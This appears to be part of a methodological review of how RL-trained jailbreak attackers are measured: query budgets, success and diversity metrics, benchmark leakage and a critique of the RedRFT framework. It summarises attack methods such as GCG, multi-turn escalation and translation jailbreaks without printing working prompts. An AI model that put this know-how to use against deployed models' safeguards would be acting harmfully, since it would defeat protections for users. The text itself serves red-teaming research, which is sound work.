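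### What counts as an attempt in RFT?

An RFT attacker has usually queried the target thousands of times before evaluation begins. "One attempt per goal" then describes the evaluation but not the full cost of the attack. If training uses *T* target replies and the finished attacker makes *K* attempts at each of *G* goals, the average number of replies per goal is

$$\frac{T}{G}+K$$

AdvGRPO's single-turn training takes about 6,400 replies if its batch size counts goals. With 100 goals and one attempt at each after training, the total is about 65 replies per goal, compared with 50 in the repeated-sampling baseline. With 10,000 goals, it is fewer than two. Training uses fewer replies than the baseline once there are about 131 goals. The GFlowNet procedure, which needs 1.6 million training replies, would have to cover almost 33,000 goals to match the baseline. These figures compare only the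 number of replies, and the methods may succeed at different rates. Training suits a developer who wants to test one target on many goals, but it is less attractive if every new version of the target requires another training run.

Target replies also account for only part of the computation an attack uses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that two attacks with the same number of replies can use very different amounts of computation because of auxiliary models, gradient calculations and the length of the replies. AdvGRPO, for example, calls GPT-4.1 for its training reward.

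Some papers do not separate training from evaluation. The rate that Hong and colleagues report includes failures from early in training, so it measures the yield of the whole search and is more informative about how much work it takes to find failures. Lee and colleagues instead sample 10,000 prompts to measure each method, or 1,024 from the trained attacker when they test whether its attacks work on other targets. A rate for the finished attacker is a better guide to what it can do.

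The choice of goals matters even more. Suppose a target always answers five out of 100 kinds of harmful request and always refuses the other 95. An attacker that can choose its own goals could make only those five kinds of request and succeed every time. If researchers instead assign all 100 kinds equally often, no attacker can score more than 5%. CRT and AdvGRPO differ in whether the attacker chooses its goals, so their success rates would not be comparable even with the same target and judge.

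When researchers assign goals and allow several prompts for each, they can measure success as the share of prompts that succeed or the share of goals achieved by at least one prompt. With ten goals and eight prompts each, a narrow attacker that succeeds with every prompt on three goals and fails on the other seven scores 30% on both measures. A broad attacker that succeeds with exactly one prompt on every goal scores 12.5% per prompt and 100% per goal, so the two measures rank the attackers in opposite orders.

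A success rate per prompt can also be high because the attacker has found a single weakness, as Lee and colleagues' plain RL attacker did with Gemma-2B-it. When they tried its near-identical prompts on ten other models, the success rate was 90.81% on Mistral-7B and zero on the other nine. The GFlowNet attacker had a lower success rate on Gemma but scored between 23% and 77% on the other ten models. The RL attacker's repetition was a serious flaw that could not be seen from its success rate on Gemma.

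### Four measures of diversity

Researchers report diversity scores to detect this kind of repetition. One of the most common is SelfBLEU, which measures shared wording. It is based on BLEU, a score from machine translation that rises as more of a text's word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. SelfBLEU uses the rest of the collection as the references. For a collection *S*, *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) defines it as

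$$\text{SelfBLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\text{BLEU}\big(x,\,S\setminus\{x\}\big)$$

Papers usually report one minus this value, so that a higher score means more varied wording. They differ in the length of the word sequences they compare. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) compares single words, while Hong and colleagues use sequences of two to five words. For example, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a single-word score would treat them as identical. They share three of their four two-word sequences but no three-word sequences, so a score based only on three-word sequences would treat them as completely different.

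Mean pairwise embedding distance compares meaning. The distance *d* between two prompts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their sentence embeddings. For *n* prompts, the mean is

$$\bar d=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}$$

Hong and colleagues' printed formula for diversity adds up the similarities between all pairs of prompts, divides the sum by twice the number of prompts and subtracts the result from one. For 100 identical prompts, this gives −49, although the paper describes the score as normalised. The program presumably divides by the number of pairs instead, and the public code should show whether it does. Similarly, the printed SelfBLEU formula adds the scores for four sequence lengths, although the text describes an average.

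Nearest-neighbour distance looks only at the closest other prompt:

$$d_{\text{NN}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\min_{j\ne i}d_{ij}$$

This is a much stricter test for near-copies. Some versions use several neighbours, and Zheng and colleagues base RedRFT's diversity score on the distance to the *k*-th nearest one. Despite its name, the "Distance Nearest" score in *PersonaTeaming* is an average of pairwise distances between "attack embeddings", which describe how successful prompts differ from others.

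Topic coverage is the share of a fixed list of topics, such as fraud or harassment, in which the attacker has at least one success. Researchers can measure coverage of attack strategies the same way. Both measures require a list of categories and a way to assign prompts to them, but they can reveal repetition that text similarity misses. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that varied embeddings do not guarantee varied attack styles or types of risk. *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents, reports that attackers can satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies.

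*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which introduced Self-RedTeam, shows why counting categories is not enough to measure diversity. GPT-4o classified the strategies in about 250 attacks from each of two models. For the model trained only as an attacker, 214 of 248 attacks (86.3%) embedded the request in a detailed narrative. Most of the rest were spread over several other strategies. A coverage score that requires only one example per strategy would give this attacker full credit for each of these strategies, even though it relied heavily on one.

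### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose one attacker writes 100 prompts in ten equal clusters. Prompts in the same cluster are 0.02 apart, and prompts in different clusters are 0.60 apart. Another attacker writes 100 prompts that are all 0.35 apart. The clustered set has 450 pairs within clusters and 4,500 between them, so its mean distance is

$$\frac{450\times0.02+4{,}500\times0.60}{4{,}950}\approx0.55$$

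Its nearest-neighbour distance is only 0.02, because every prompt has nine near-copies. The evenly spaced set scores 0.35 on both measures.

| Measure | Ten clusters | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Vendi score | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Groups after merging prompts closer than 0.10 | 10 | 100 |
| Groups after merging prompts closer than 0.50 | 10 | 1 |

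The Vendi score, which Zhao and colleagues also use, estimates the effective number of different items from the whole table of pairwise similarities. It is higher for the evenly spaced set here. If similar prompts are merged and the groups counted instead, which set scores higher depends on the similarity threshold for merging.

The near-copies barely lower the mean distance. If the clustered attacker wrote only one prompt per cluster, the mean would be 0.60, so adding nine near-copies of each prompt lowers it by only 0.05. The near-copies do sharply lower the nearest-neighbour distance, but that distance would stay at 0.02 if all ten clusters moved closer together, provided that they remained at least 0.02 apart. Neither distance measures how many topics the prompts cover, since the ten clusters could be ten kinds of harm or ten ways to ask about fraud.

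Zhao and colleagues' tests of DiveR-CT show a milder reversal. When they rewarded distance from all earlier prompts instead of the 16 nearest, mean distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but diversity of wording, measured with SelfBLEU, fell from 0.834 to 0.792, and both Vendi scores fell too. Their explanation is that the modified method rewards mean distance directly, so it improved that measure and worsened the others. This is plausible, although with three runs per version, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. It also suggests that a diversity measure favours an attacker trained to maximise it, much as an attacker's reward model would if used as the judge.

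Measures can also disagree about whether diversity has risen or fallen in a single experiment. One reason is that some respond mainly to the number of different items and others to how evenly those items occur. Two entropy measures show the difference:

$$H_0=\log_2(\text{number of items}),\qquad H_2=-\log_2\sum_i p_i^2$$

Here *p* is each item's share of the output. An attacker that uses four strategies equally often scores 2 bits on both measures. If an attacker uses one strategy 86% of the time and each of seven others 2% of the time, it scores 3 bits on *H*₀ but only 0.43 on *H*₂.

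*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) reports such a disagreement in ordinary text from models trained repeatedly on their own output. After nine rounds, *H*₀ had fallen by 0.81 bits, which means about 43% fewer different items, while *H*₂ had risen by 0.94 bits. *H*₀ fell and *H*₂ rose in all five runs. When the program split the text at line breaks, SelfBLEU barely changed and had no consistent direction. When it split the same text into blocks of 50 tokens, SelfBLEU fell in all five runs, which indicates greater diversity.

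### Sample size, prompt length and failed prompts

Some diversity scores change with the number of prompts sampled, even when the attacker stays the same. Suppose an attacker chooses at random from a repertoire of 100 different prompts. In a sample of ten, a given prompt has about a 9% chance of being duplicated. In a sample of 100, the chance is 63%, and in a sample of 1,000 it is almost 100%. Nearest-neighbour distance therefore falls towards zero as the sample grows, and SelfBLEU rises because there are more references to match. Mean pairwise distance stays about the same on average, and topic coverage can only rise.

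Hong and colleagues control for this by drawing 100 subsets of 100 successful prompts and averaging the scores. This is fairer than comparing collections of different sizes, and it limits the running time of SelfBLEU, which grows with the square of the collection size. But small subsets reveal little about how many different prompts an attacker can produce when that number is large. An attacker with 10,000 equally likely prompts and one with a million would both produce few exact repeats, if any, in a subset of 100.

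Prompt length creates a similar bias. Distinct-*n* is the number of different *n*-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of *n*-word sequences. If an attacker picked words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, its expected distinct-1 score would be about 0.95 over 100 words and 0.10 over 10,000, because it would run out of new words. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) therefore compares texts at fixed lengths. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposes a score adjusted for the number of distinct words expected at each length, and finds that it agrees better with human judgments. Red-teaming papers need a correction of this kind when they compare attackers whose typical prompt lengths differ. Cutting the prompts to a common length is simpler, but could remove the part that distinguishes one attack from another.

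Whether a diversity score covers all prompts or only the successful ones can matter more than either bias. For example, an attacker might produce ten identical successful prompts and 90 failed prompts that are each 0.80 away from every other prompt. The mean distance between prompts is then 0.79 over all 100 but zero over the successes. The attacker has found only one failure of the target, which the score over all prompts doesn't show.

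Lee and colleagues score all sampled prompts, including those that fail. In their test against Llama-2-7B-chat, CRT had a mean distance of 0.85 but no successful prompts, while the attacker trained on GFlowNet prompts had a mean distance of 0.68 and succeeded 62.71% of the time. Their presentation is not misleading, because they plot success and distance together and acknowledge that a random attacker would have the highest diversity. But someone who copied only the diversity scores would wrongly rank CRT higher.

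Scoring only the successes, as Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues do, avoids this, but an attacker with a few accidental successes can then look very diverse. In one of Hong and colleagues' experiments, plain RL had high embedding diversity at strict toxicity thresholds that few of its prompts passed. They rightly did not count this as good performance. A diversity score for successful prompts should be reported with the number of successes, and it is undefined when there are none. Relative scores such as Tava's Attack Diversity Retention should also be reported with the starting value, because an attacker that started with very little variety can retain most of it.

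### The weights inside a combined score

A single number for success and diversity would make attackers easier to rank. The simplest option is a weighted average, where *w* is the importance of success:

$$w\cdot\text{ASR}+(1-w)\cdot\text{diversity}$$

Zhao and colleagues' results for CRT show how much depends on *w*. These are two settings of the same method:

| Weight on harm in training | ASR | Wording diversity (SelfBLEU) | Mean embedding distance |
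|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.802 | 0.363 |

With wording diversity, the setting of 1.0 scores best if *w* is above about 0.57, and the setting of 0.4 scores best if *w* is below that. With mean embedding distance, the setting of 1.0 scores best whenever *w* is above about 0.02. Giving success and diversity equal weight therefore favours 0.4 under wording diversity and 1.0 under mean embedding distance. The units are not equivalent, and a measure whose values barely differ between attackers has little influence on the result, whatever its weight.

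An average can also rank a useless attacker above a useful one. With equal weights, CRT would score 0.425 against Llama-2-7B-chat, from zero success and a distance of 0.85. An attacker with 40% success and a distance of 0.40 would score 0.40, even though it had found some harmful responses. Multiplying success by diversity fixes this case, since zero success gives zero overall. But a product also sets a trade-off between the two, because doubling the success rate counts as much as doubling the diversity score. A developer looking for one catastrophic failure has no reason to accept the same trade-off as one collecting varied examples for safety training.

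Researchers can avoid choosing weights by reporting both scores and claiming an overall win only when one attacker is better on both, though this leaves some pairs unranked. They can also compare diversity at similar success rates, as Zhao and colleagues do, but the result then depends on the rate. At a success rate of about 87%, DiveR-CT leads CRT by 0.176 on wording diversity. At about 69%, the lead is 0.032, and in the lowest group, where the success rates are 49% and 44%, it is 0.014. The two smaller leads are within the variation between runs, so on this measure DiveR-CT has a clear advantage only at the highest success rate.

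## Why do general jailbreak benchmarks not settle the comparison?

Since 2024, researchers have had shared benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. These benchmarks standardize many of the choices that make success rates hard to compare, such as which requests to test and what counts as a success. But they evaluate only the finished attack. If one attacker had ten times as much training as another, their scores would not reveal the difference.

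### What the benchmarks fix

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated red teaming. Under the word-matching metrics of those papers, changing the length of the target's reply could shift a success rate by up to 30%. *HarmBench* replaced these set-ups with a single one that has 510 harmful requests, 100 for validation and 410 for testing. The target generates 512 tokens, picking the most likely token at each step. For most requests, a fixed classifier labels whether the target at least tried to do what was asked.

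In their original experiments, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well on all of them. None of the text attacks trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, although Perez and colleagues had published such a method two years earlier.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) fixes 100 harmful requests, a judge (Llama-3-70B) and four targets: Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers submit their prompts along with the attack's settings. They may not use the benchmark's judge in the attack itself, so an RFT attack could not use it as the reward model. The benchmark leaves the choice of attack code and settings to researchers, because Chao and colleagues expected them to adapt attacks to particular defences.

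Their strongest attack in 2024 combined a hand-optimised prompt template with random search. It succeeded on 90% of requests against Llama-2 with an average of 25 queries, but this count omits the queries used to optimise the template and prepare the starting text for the search. Under the same rule, a trained attacker would appear to need very few queries, because the count would exclude those used in training. For example, it would leave out the GFlowNet attacker's 1.6 million training replies.

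Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, were responding to exaggerated claims. One paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when they tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests and scores each response by

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

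where *refused* is 0 or 1 and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. Researchers choose their own targets.

StrongREJECT and HarmBench can rank the same attacks differently. Suppose attack A gets the target to attempt 80% of requests, with an average quality of 0.4, and attack B gets it to attempt 60%, with an average quality of 0.8. HarmBench ranks A higher because it counts even an incorrect attempt as a success. StrongREJECT scores A at 0.32 and B at 0.48. Such a reversal could well happen in practice, since Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to make the target less capable.

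*AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a toolkit that combines the requests from all three benchmarks with 12 attacks and 13 judges. It also corrects errors in how earlier programs prepared text for the target. These corrections raised the success rate of GCG, which searches for text to append to a request, by up to 28% with the same model weights, requests and algorithm. Two groups that both report "GCG on HarmBench" may therefore have run noticeably different tests.

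The toolkit records queries, time and computation, and separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample responses to it. RFT papers need the same separation, but *AdversariaLLM* has no standard recipe for training an attacker by reinforcement learning. Its closest attack, REINFORCE-GCG, does not train an attacker model. Researchers can add their own attacks, but if they train an attacker elsewhere and add only the finished model, the toolkit's records would leave out the resources used for training.

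The table shows which parts of RFT training and reporting each benchmark or toolkit fixes.

| Choice | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's starting model | No | No | No | No |
| Training data | No, but bars test requests | No | No | No, but offers repeatable splits |
| Reward model | No, but advises a separate judge | No, but bars its own judge | No | No |
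| Training budget | No | No, but reports attack queries | No | No, but records attack costs |
| Training seeds | No | No | No | No |
| Diversity measure | No | No | No | No |

These benchmarks still make RFT papers easier to compare. HarmBench supplied requests and a classifier that Bullwinkel and colleagues could apply to both AdvGRPO and SEMA, so the result didn't depend on either team's preferred judge. But papers that report HarmBench results may not use the same requests. *SEMA* (2026) reports results on the 159 standard text requests in HarmBench's test set. In the AdvGRPO paper, the attackers' success rates on HarmBench are all multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with using the full set of 200 standard requests, including those meant for validation.

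### When test requests leak into training

An attack such as PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt, starts afresh with each request, whereas a trained attacker keeps what it learned from earlier requests in its weights. If a test request closely resembles one from training, the attacker may reuse a prompt that worked before, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar request.

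Overlap between training and test requests is hard to avoid with AdvBench, the source of AdvGRPO's training requests. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. A random split that held out a quarter of the requests would put about 18 of these in training and six in the test. The chance that all 24 would land in the same set is about 0.1%. No request would appear word for word in both sets, but the attacker would have trained on requests very similar to those six.

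If a share *q* of the test requests have close matches in training, the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=q\,s_{\text{seen}}+(1-q)\,s_{\text{new}}$$

where *s* is the success rate on each kind of request. With a quarter of the requests matched, 95% success on those and 60% on the rest, the attacker scores about 69%. Researchers can prevent this by grouping paraphrases before they split the data, so that each group falls entirely on one side.

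Testing on a different benchmark reduces the overlap between training and test requests but may not remove it. Of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, 18 come from AdvBench, as do about a tenth of StrongREJECT's. Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard requests on earlier datasets, including AdvBench. They prohibit tuning on test requests or "semantically identical" ones, so training on AdvBench could break the rule by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report checking for matches between AdvBench and HarmBench.

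A more serious overlap affects the AdvGRPO paper's comparison with SEMA. Both attackers were tested on a 25% split of AdvBench held out from AdvGRPO's training, but *SEMA* describes training on 80% of AdvBench, or 416 requests, which leaves 104 unseen. Nearly all the AdvBench rates in the AdvGRPO paper fit a test set of 120 requests. If the SEMA team supplied attackers trained as its paper describes, at least 16 of those 120 requests were in their training data. If the two splits were random and independent, the expected number is 96.

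SEMA had probably trained on most of the requests in the AdvBench test, while AdvGRPO had trained on none of them, which may explain part of SEMA's small lead on AdvBench. The HarmBench comparison, which AdvGRPO won, is fairer because neither attacker trained on HarmBench requests. SEMA's headline AdvBench rates also cover all 520 requests, including the 416 used in training, although an appendix compares the training and test portions.

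### What a holdout tests

Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack method as built with one system, set of prompts and judge, then tested with a system, prompts and judge that may each be the same or different. Researchers can hold out any of the three, each to answer a different question. Here are the results for AdvGRPO's 14-billion-parameter attackers, which trained against GPT-4.1. The held-out targets are Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

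| Requests | Target | One turn | Several turns | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench test split | GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 90.0% | New requests from the training source |
| HarmBench | GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 91.0% | Requests from another source |
| AdvBench test split | Held-out targets | 69.1–77.5% | 88.3–92.5% | Unfamiliar targets |
| HarmBench | Held-out targets | 61.0–68.5% | 82.0–88.5% | Another source and unfamiliar targets |

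Changing the source of requests made almost no difference against GPT-4.1. Changing the target mattered more, especially for the single-turn attacker, which lost between 11 and 18.5 points on HarmBench. The multi-turn attacker lost between 2.5 and 9 points, perhaps because it can read an unfamiliar target's replies and adjust.

These differences do not directly measure how well the training transfers. The held-out targets are small open-weight models and may be easier to attack than GPT-4.1. If so, the attacker's success rate could stay nearly as high even if some of what it learned is useless against them. The untrained Qwen model's success rate against the same three targets would show how much training helped, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report it only against GPT-4.1.

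A holdout also loses its value if researchers use it to make decisions. Suppose they train attackers with five different reward weights and keep the one that scores best on HarmBench's test requests. Those requests have then influenced the choice of attacker, even though the attacker never trained on them. HarmBench provides validation requests for such choices. Researchers also need separate target models for choosing settings and for the final test.

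### Attackers that choose their own topics

CRT, DiveR-CT and the tasks that Zheng and colleagues standardise don't fit these benchmarks well because they don't give the attacker a harmful request to pursue. HarmBench's classifier judges a response against a particular request, and CRT prompts don't come with one.

Researchers could add a HarmBench request to CRT's starting text and reward the attacker for fulfilling it. That would be a reasonable experiment, but it would test a new method, because the published version of CRT explores freely. CRT's novelty rewards might also push a goal-directed attacker away from the assigned request.

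Researchers could also treat each prompt the attacker writes as the request and score the response with StrongREJECT. But its formula has no term for harm, because the requests in its dataset had already been checked to be forbidden. If the attacker asked for a soup recipe and the target gave a specific, convincing answer, the response would get the top score of 1.

Researchers could still use a shared list to measure coverage by sorting successful attacks into HarmBench's categories and counting how many categories each attacker reached. But this count would give no credit for finding a new kind of failure, and finding unexpected failures is a main reason to let an attacker choose its own topics.

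### Old targets and saturated scores

A benchmark can separate two methods only if its targets are neither too easy nor too hard for both. On Llama-2, Chao and colleagues measured success rates of 90% for the random-search attack, 3% for GCG, and 0% for both PAIR and a popular hand-written template. These results show that random search was the strongest attack, but they can't rank PAIR against the template. On Vicuna, the same template succeeded 90% of the time, one point more than random search.

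Repeated attempts can also push scores close to 100%. *SEMA* reports 99.7% success against GPT-4.1-mini on 159 HarmBench requests with up to 20 attempts per request, so a better attacker could gain at most 0.3 points. With one attempt the rate is 79.8%, which means the same requests and target can still separate methods if researchers allow fewer attempts.

A harder target can also change how large an attack's lead appears. Against GPT-4.1-mini, SEMA's single-attempt success rate on HarmBench was 32 points higher than that of Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually over a conversation. Against GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, SEMA scored 39.0% and Crescendo 35.2%. That gap is about six of the 159 requests, and sampling alone would give it a standard error of roughly five points if the two results were independent. Under another judge, both scored 15.1%. SEMA's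 attacker for GPT-oss-20B used a different base model, so the target may not explain all of the change.

Newer targets would help, but the benchmarks' software also needs maintenance. SourcePulse's undated page *HarmBench by centerforaisafety* lists the last change to HarmBench's code as a year old. HELM, a general framework for evaluating language models, stopped adding features and evaluations in June 2026. Its *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that tests may break as companies change their interfaces or withdraw models. JailbreakBench faces the same risk because its targets include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which only their provider can run.

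A benchmark's requests and classifiers can outlast its original software. The AdvGRPO and SEMA papers, for example, both used HarmBench's requests and classifiers in 2026. But scores against a new target can't be compared with earlier scores unless someone also runs the older attackers against that target. Running an older trained attacker requires its saved weights or another training run.

JailbreakBench's archive of prompts and responses lets researchers score old responses with a better judge, even after the target has disappeared, and send old prompts to a new target. Resending prompts would also work for SEMA, which writes all its messages in advance, but it would not be a fair test of AdvGRPO's multi-turn attacker, which would have written different messages in response to the new target's replies.

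## What does RedRFT standardise, and what did it find?

RedRFT standardises much of the attacker's training, which general jailbreak benchmarks leave to each research group. Zheng and colleagues implemented five methods in one PPO program and trained them on the same tasks, with the same models and number of queries. Using one program removes a possible reason for the disagreements between the published results of CRT and DiveR-CT, which originally used different training libraries.

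Libraries such as TRL, OpenRLHF and RL4LMs already offered PPO code, but they focus on making models safer and better aligned with human preferences. A red team would still have to add a target, judges and novelty rewards. RedRFT supplies these as interchangeable modules and keeps the main program for each method in a single file, so a reader can follow the procedure without searching through a large library.

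### The shared experiment

Both of RedRFT's tasks follow the same steps. The program draws a starting text, the attacker writes up to ten tokens, and the target replies with thirty. One classifier estimates how toxic the reply is, which gives the reward, and another estimates how much the attacker's prompt looks like gibberish, which gives a cost. The program records every exchange to compute the novelty rewards and the final scores.

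| Choice | Text continuation | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | First four words of a film review | A list that begins with one Alpaca instruction |
| Attacker | GPT-2 | GPT-2 |
| Target | GPT-2 | GPT-2 tuned on Alpaca instructions |
| Text sent to the target | Starting text and the attacker's words | The attacker's words only |
| Toxicity classifier | A hate-speech detector | A different hate-speech classifier |
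| Gibberish classifier | The same for both tasks | The same for both tasks |

Each run makes 50,000 queries in batches of 256, and each experiment uses three seeds. The learning rate is 0.00003, and the KL penalty and the entropy bonus each have a weight of 0.001. The paper's list of settings omits PPO's clipping range, the LoRA rank and the number of neighbours in the diversity score. Anyone using the public code can look these up, but someone rebuilding RedRFT from the paper alone would have to guess them.

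Zheng and colleagues chose a different toxicity classifier for each task to show that their framework is insensitive to the choice of classifier, but the experiment cannot show this because the target and the starting texts also change between tasks. Even if the five methods ranked in the same order on both tasks, the effect of the new classifier could have cancelled out the effect of the new target. Training on each task with each classifier would separate the two effects.

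RedRFT also reuses the toxicity scores from training in its final evaluation, so the reward model and the judge are the same classifier. An attacker that learns to exploit the classifier's mistakes therefore keeps its inflated scores in the evaluation. The framework accepts other judges, including language models such as GPT-4o, so researchers could rescore the recorded replies with a different judge.

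### The diversity score

Zheng and colleagues object to evaluating diversity with the novelty bonuses that an attacker receives during training. The record of earlier prompts is still growing then, so a prompt can receive a high bonus the first time it appears even if the attacker later repeats it a thousand times. RedRFT recalculates diversity from the complete record after training ends. The objection doesn't apply to every earlier paper, since Hong and colleagues had already measured diversity on samples of successful prompts.

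The new score comes from entropy, which is high when prompts are spread widely and low when they bunch together. A prompt in a sparse region is more surprising and gets a higher score. To estimate how crowded a region is, the program turns each prompt into a sentence embedding with *d* numbers and finds the distance κ to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. For a record of |*B*| prompts, the estimated density ρ and the diversity score are

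$$\hat\rho(x)\approx\frac{k}{|B|\,\kappa^{d}},\qquad r^{\text{div}}=-\ln\hat\rho(x)\approx\ln\kappa$$

The second approximation drops two quantities from the exact logarithm, ln(|*B*|/*k*) + *d* ln κ. These are the first term, which is the same for every prompt in the record, and the fixed multiplier *d*. Dropping them changes the size of the scores but not which prompts count as more diverse.

*k* determines how much repetition the score can detect. If *k* is 10 and the attacker writes ten identical prompts, each one has only nine copies, so its tenth neighbour is a different prompt. All ten can get high diversity scores if no other prompt is close by. The neighbours can also include failed prompts and gibberish, so a successful prompt may get a low diversity score because the attacker wrote many similar failures before finding it.

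When the program counts results, the gibberish filter removes nonsensical prompts, because random strings would otherwise look very diverse. But the filter checks each prompt separately, while the training constraint applies to the average score. Suppose both limits are 0.1, and half of an attacker's prompts have a gibberish score of 0.05 and the other half 0.15. The attacker meets the constraint, but the filter discards half of its prompts.

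### Can the combined score be read on a scale from 0 to 1?

RedRFT reports the share of prompts above each toxicity threshold and the share above each diversity threshold. It also combines toxicity and diversity in one score, which the paper defines as

$$\sum_{x\in B} r^{\text{tox}}\,r^{\text{div}}\;\mathbf 1\big(r^{\text{tox}}>\tau_{\text{tox}},\ c^{\text{gib}}<\tau_{\text{gib}}\big)$$

The bold 1 equals one if the prompt passes both tests and zero otherwise. Zheng and colleagues write that none of the existing methods scored above 0.5 and conclude that there is "significant room for improvement".

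A sum over 50,000 prompts would normally be far larger than 0.5, since staying below that requires an average contribution of less than 0.00001. The program presumably divides by the number of prompts, as the paper's formulas for the toxicity and diversity shares do. An appendix that derives the diversity score also equates an average with a sum, which suggests that the authors simply left out the division.

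Dividing by the number of prompts would still not put the score on a scale from 0 to 1. The sentence model normally gives embeddings of length 1, so the distance between two prompts is below 1 whenever their cosine similarity is above 0.5. The logarithm is then negative, so under the printed formula a prompt with a close neighbour would lower the total, and a more toxic reply from the target would lower it further.

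The program may avoid this by adding a constant or rescaling the diversity scores, but the choice can determine which attacker scores higher. Suppose every prompt from attacker A has a toxicity of 0.9 and a κ of 0.5, and every prompt from attacker B has a toxicity of 0.5 and a κ of 0.9. The table shows their average scores when all prompts pass the filter.

| Constant added to ln κ | Attacker A | Attacker B |
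|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.95 |

Attacker B leads until the constant reaches 2, when A overtakes it. The larger constant makes the difference in diversity smaller relative to the total, so toxicity counts for more.

The meaning of a score of 0.5 also depends on this choice. In a large set of vectors of length 1, the average squared distance between vectors is at most about 2. If the program averaged the printed formula, no attacker could therefore score above about 0.35. If it used ln(1 + κ), which is never negative, the limit would be about 0.88. A score of 0.5 would be impossible with the printed formula, but more than half of the maximum with ln(1 + κ).

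If the program instead rescales diversity from 0 to 1, it needs to use the same limits for every method. If it set the limits from each attacker's own prompts, a repetitive attacker's most unusual prompt would get the same top score as a varied attacker's. The public code should show which of these it does. Until a paper states the rule, the combined score can be used to rank methods within one version of the program, but its distance from 1 is a poor measure of how much room for improvement remains.

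### How standardising changed the baselines

RedRFT compares plain PPO, TDiv, CRT, DiveR-CT and CALM. CALM is an earlier method by Zheng and several co-authors that gives a novelty reward at every token. The reward is larger when the text so far is rare both in the record and in the current attacker's output. All five methods needed some adaptation to fit the shared program.

| Method | Earlier version | Version in RedRFT |
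|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Perez and colleagues' harm score and KL penalty, with weights that add up to 1 | Harm score, KL penalty with a small fixed weight and, apparently, a gibberish penalty |
| TDiv | Reward for varied responses, described in words | A newly written formula that compares responses within a batch |
| CRT | Entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 | Entropy weight of 0.001, and a limited sample of earlier prompts for judging novelty of wording |
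| DiveR-CT | Maximises novelty, subject to a minimum harm score and a limit on gibberish | Maximises harm and novelty, subject only to the limit on gibberish |
| CALM | Estimates rarity with a trained network | Estimates rarity from nearest neighbours |

The change to DiveR-CT matters most. Zhao and colleagues' version gave the attacker no incentive to raise the harm score once the average passed the minimum, whereas RedRFT's default version rewards every increase. The method RedRFT tests as DiveR-CT is closer to CRT with a nearest-neighbour bonus and an adjustable gibberish penalty.

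Zheng and colleagues made this change to standardise the objective, and they note that users can add a harm constraint by changing one line of the configuration. This makes the original idea easy to test, but a result from the default setting is not evidence for or against Zhao and colleagues' main proposal.

For CRT, comparing the wording of each new prompt with every earlier one became too slow, so RedRFT compares it with a sample three times the batch size, or 768 prompts with the default settings. Near the end of a run, that is about 1.5% of the earlier prompts, so the sample will probably miss an exact copy of a single earlier prompt. But if the attacker has already written the same prompt 100 times, the chance that the sample contains at least one copy is about 79%.

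According to Zheng and colleagues, the original paper describes the TDiv reward as a distance between responses in the same batch but doesn't define it formally. Their version adds up the negative similarities, so its value depends on the batch size as well as on how varied the responses are. With a weight of 1, a larger batch could make novelty count for more relative to harm. Someone else following the same description could average the similarities instead and get a different attacker.

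The original CALM used random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The prediction error is larger on unfamiliar text, so it serves as a measure of novelty. RedRFT replaces this with a nearest-neighbour estimator, so that differences in the estimator no longer affect the comparison with the other methods. But poor results for CALM in RedRFT could come from the new estimator and would not necessarily count against the original method.

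The printed objective for CRT subtracts the gibberish score multiplied by a weight, but the table of settings gives that weight as −1, so the two together would reward gibberish. The program presumably penalises gibberish, as the paper's description of CRT implies.

Henderson and colleagues recommend comparing a new implementation's results with those of the original code, but Zheng and colleagues do not report such a comparison. A benchmark could do this by separately running each method with its published settings, before making the changes that allow the methods to be compared. If the scores matched, later differences could not come from mistakes in the new code.

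### Do constraints make better attackers?

Zheng and colleagues report that methods with constraints did better; for example, DiveR-CT beat CRT and plain PPO. They credit the Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on gibberish. However, DiveR-CT also differs from CRT in its nearest-neighbour novelty reward, which changed both success and diversity in Zhao and colleagues' test. The comparison with plain PPO isolates the constraint even less well, because plain PPO has no novelty reward.

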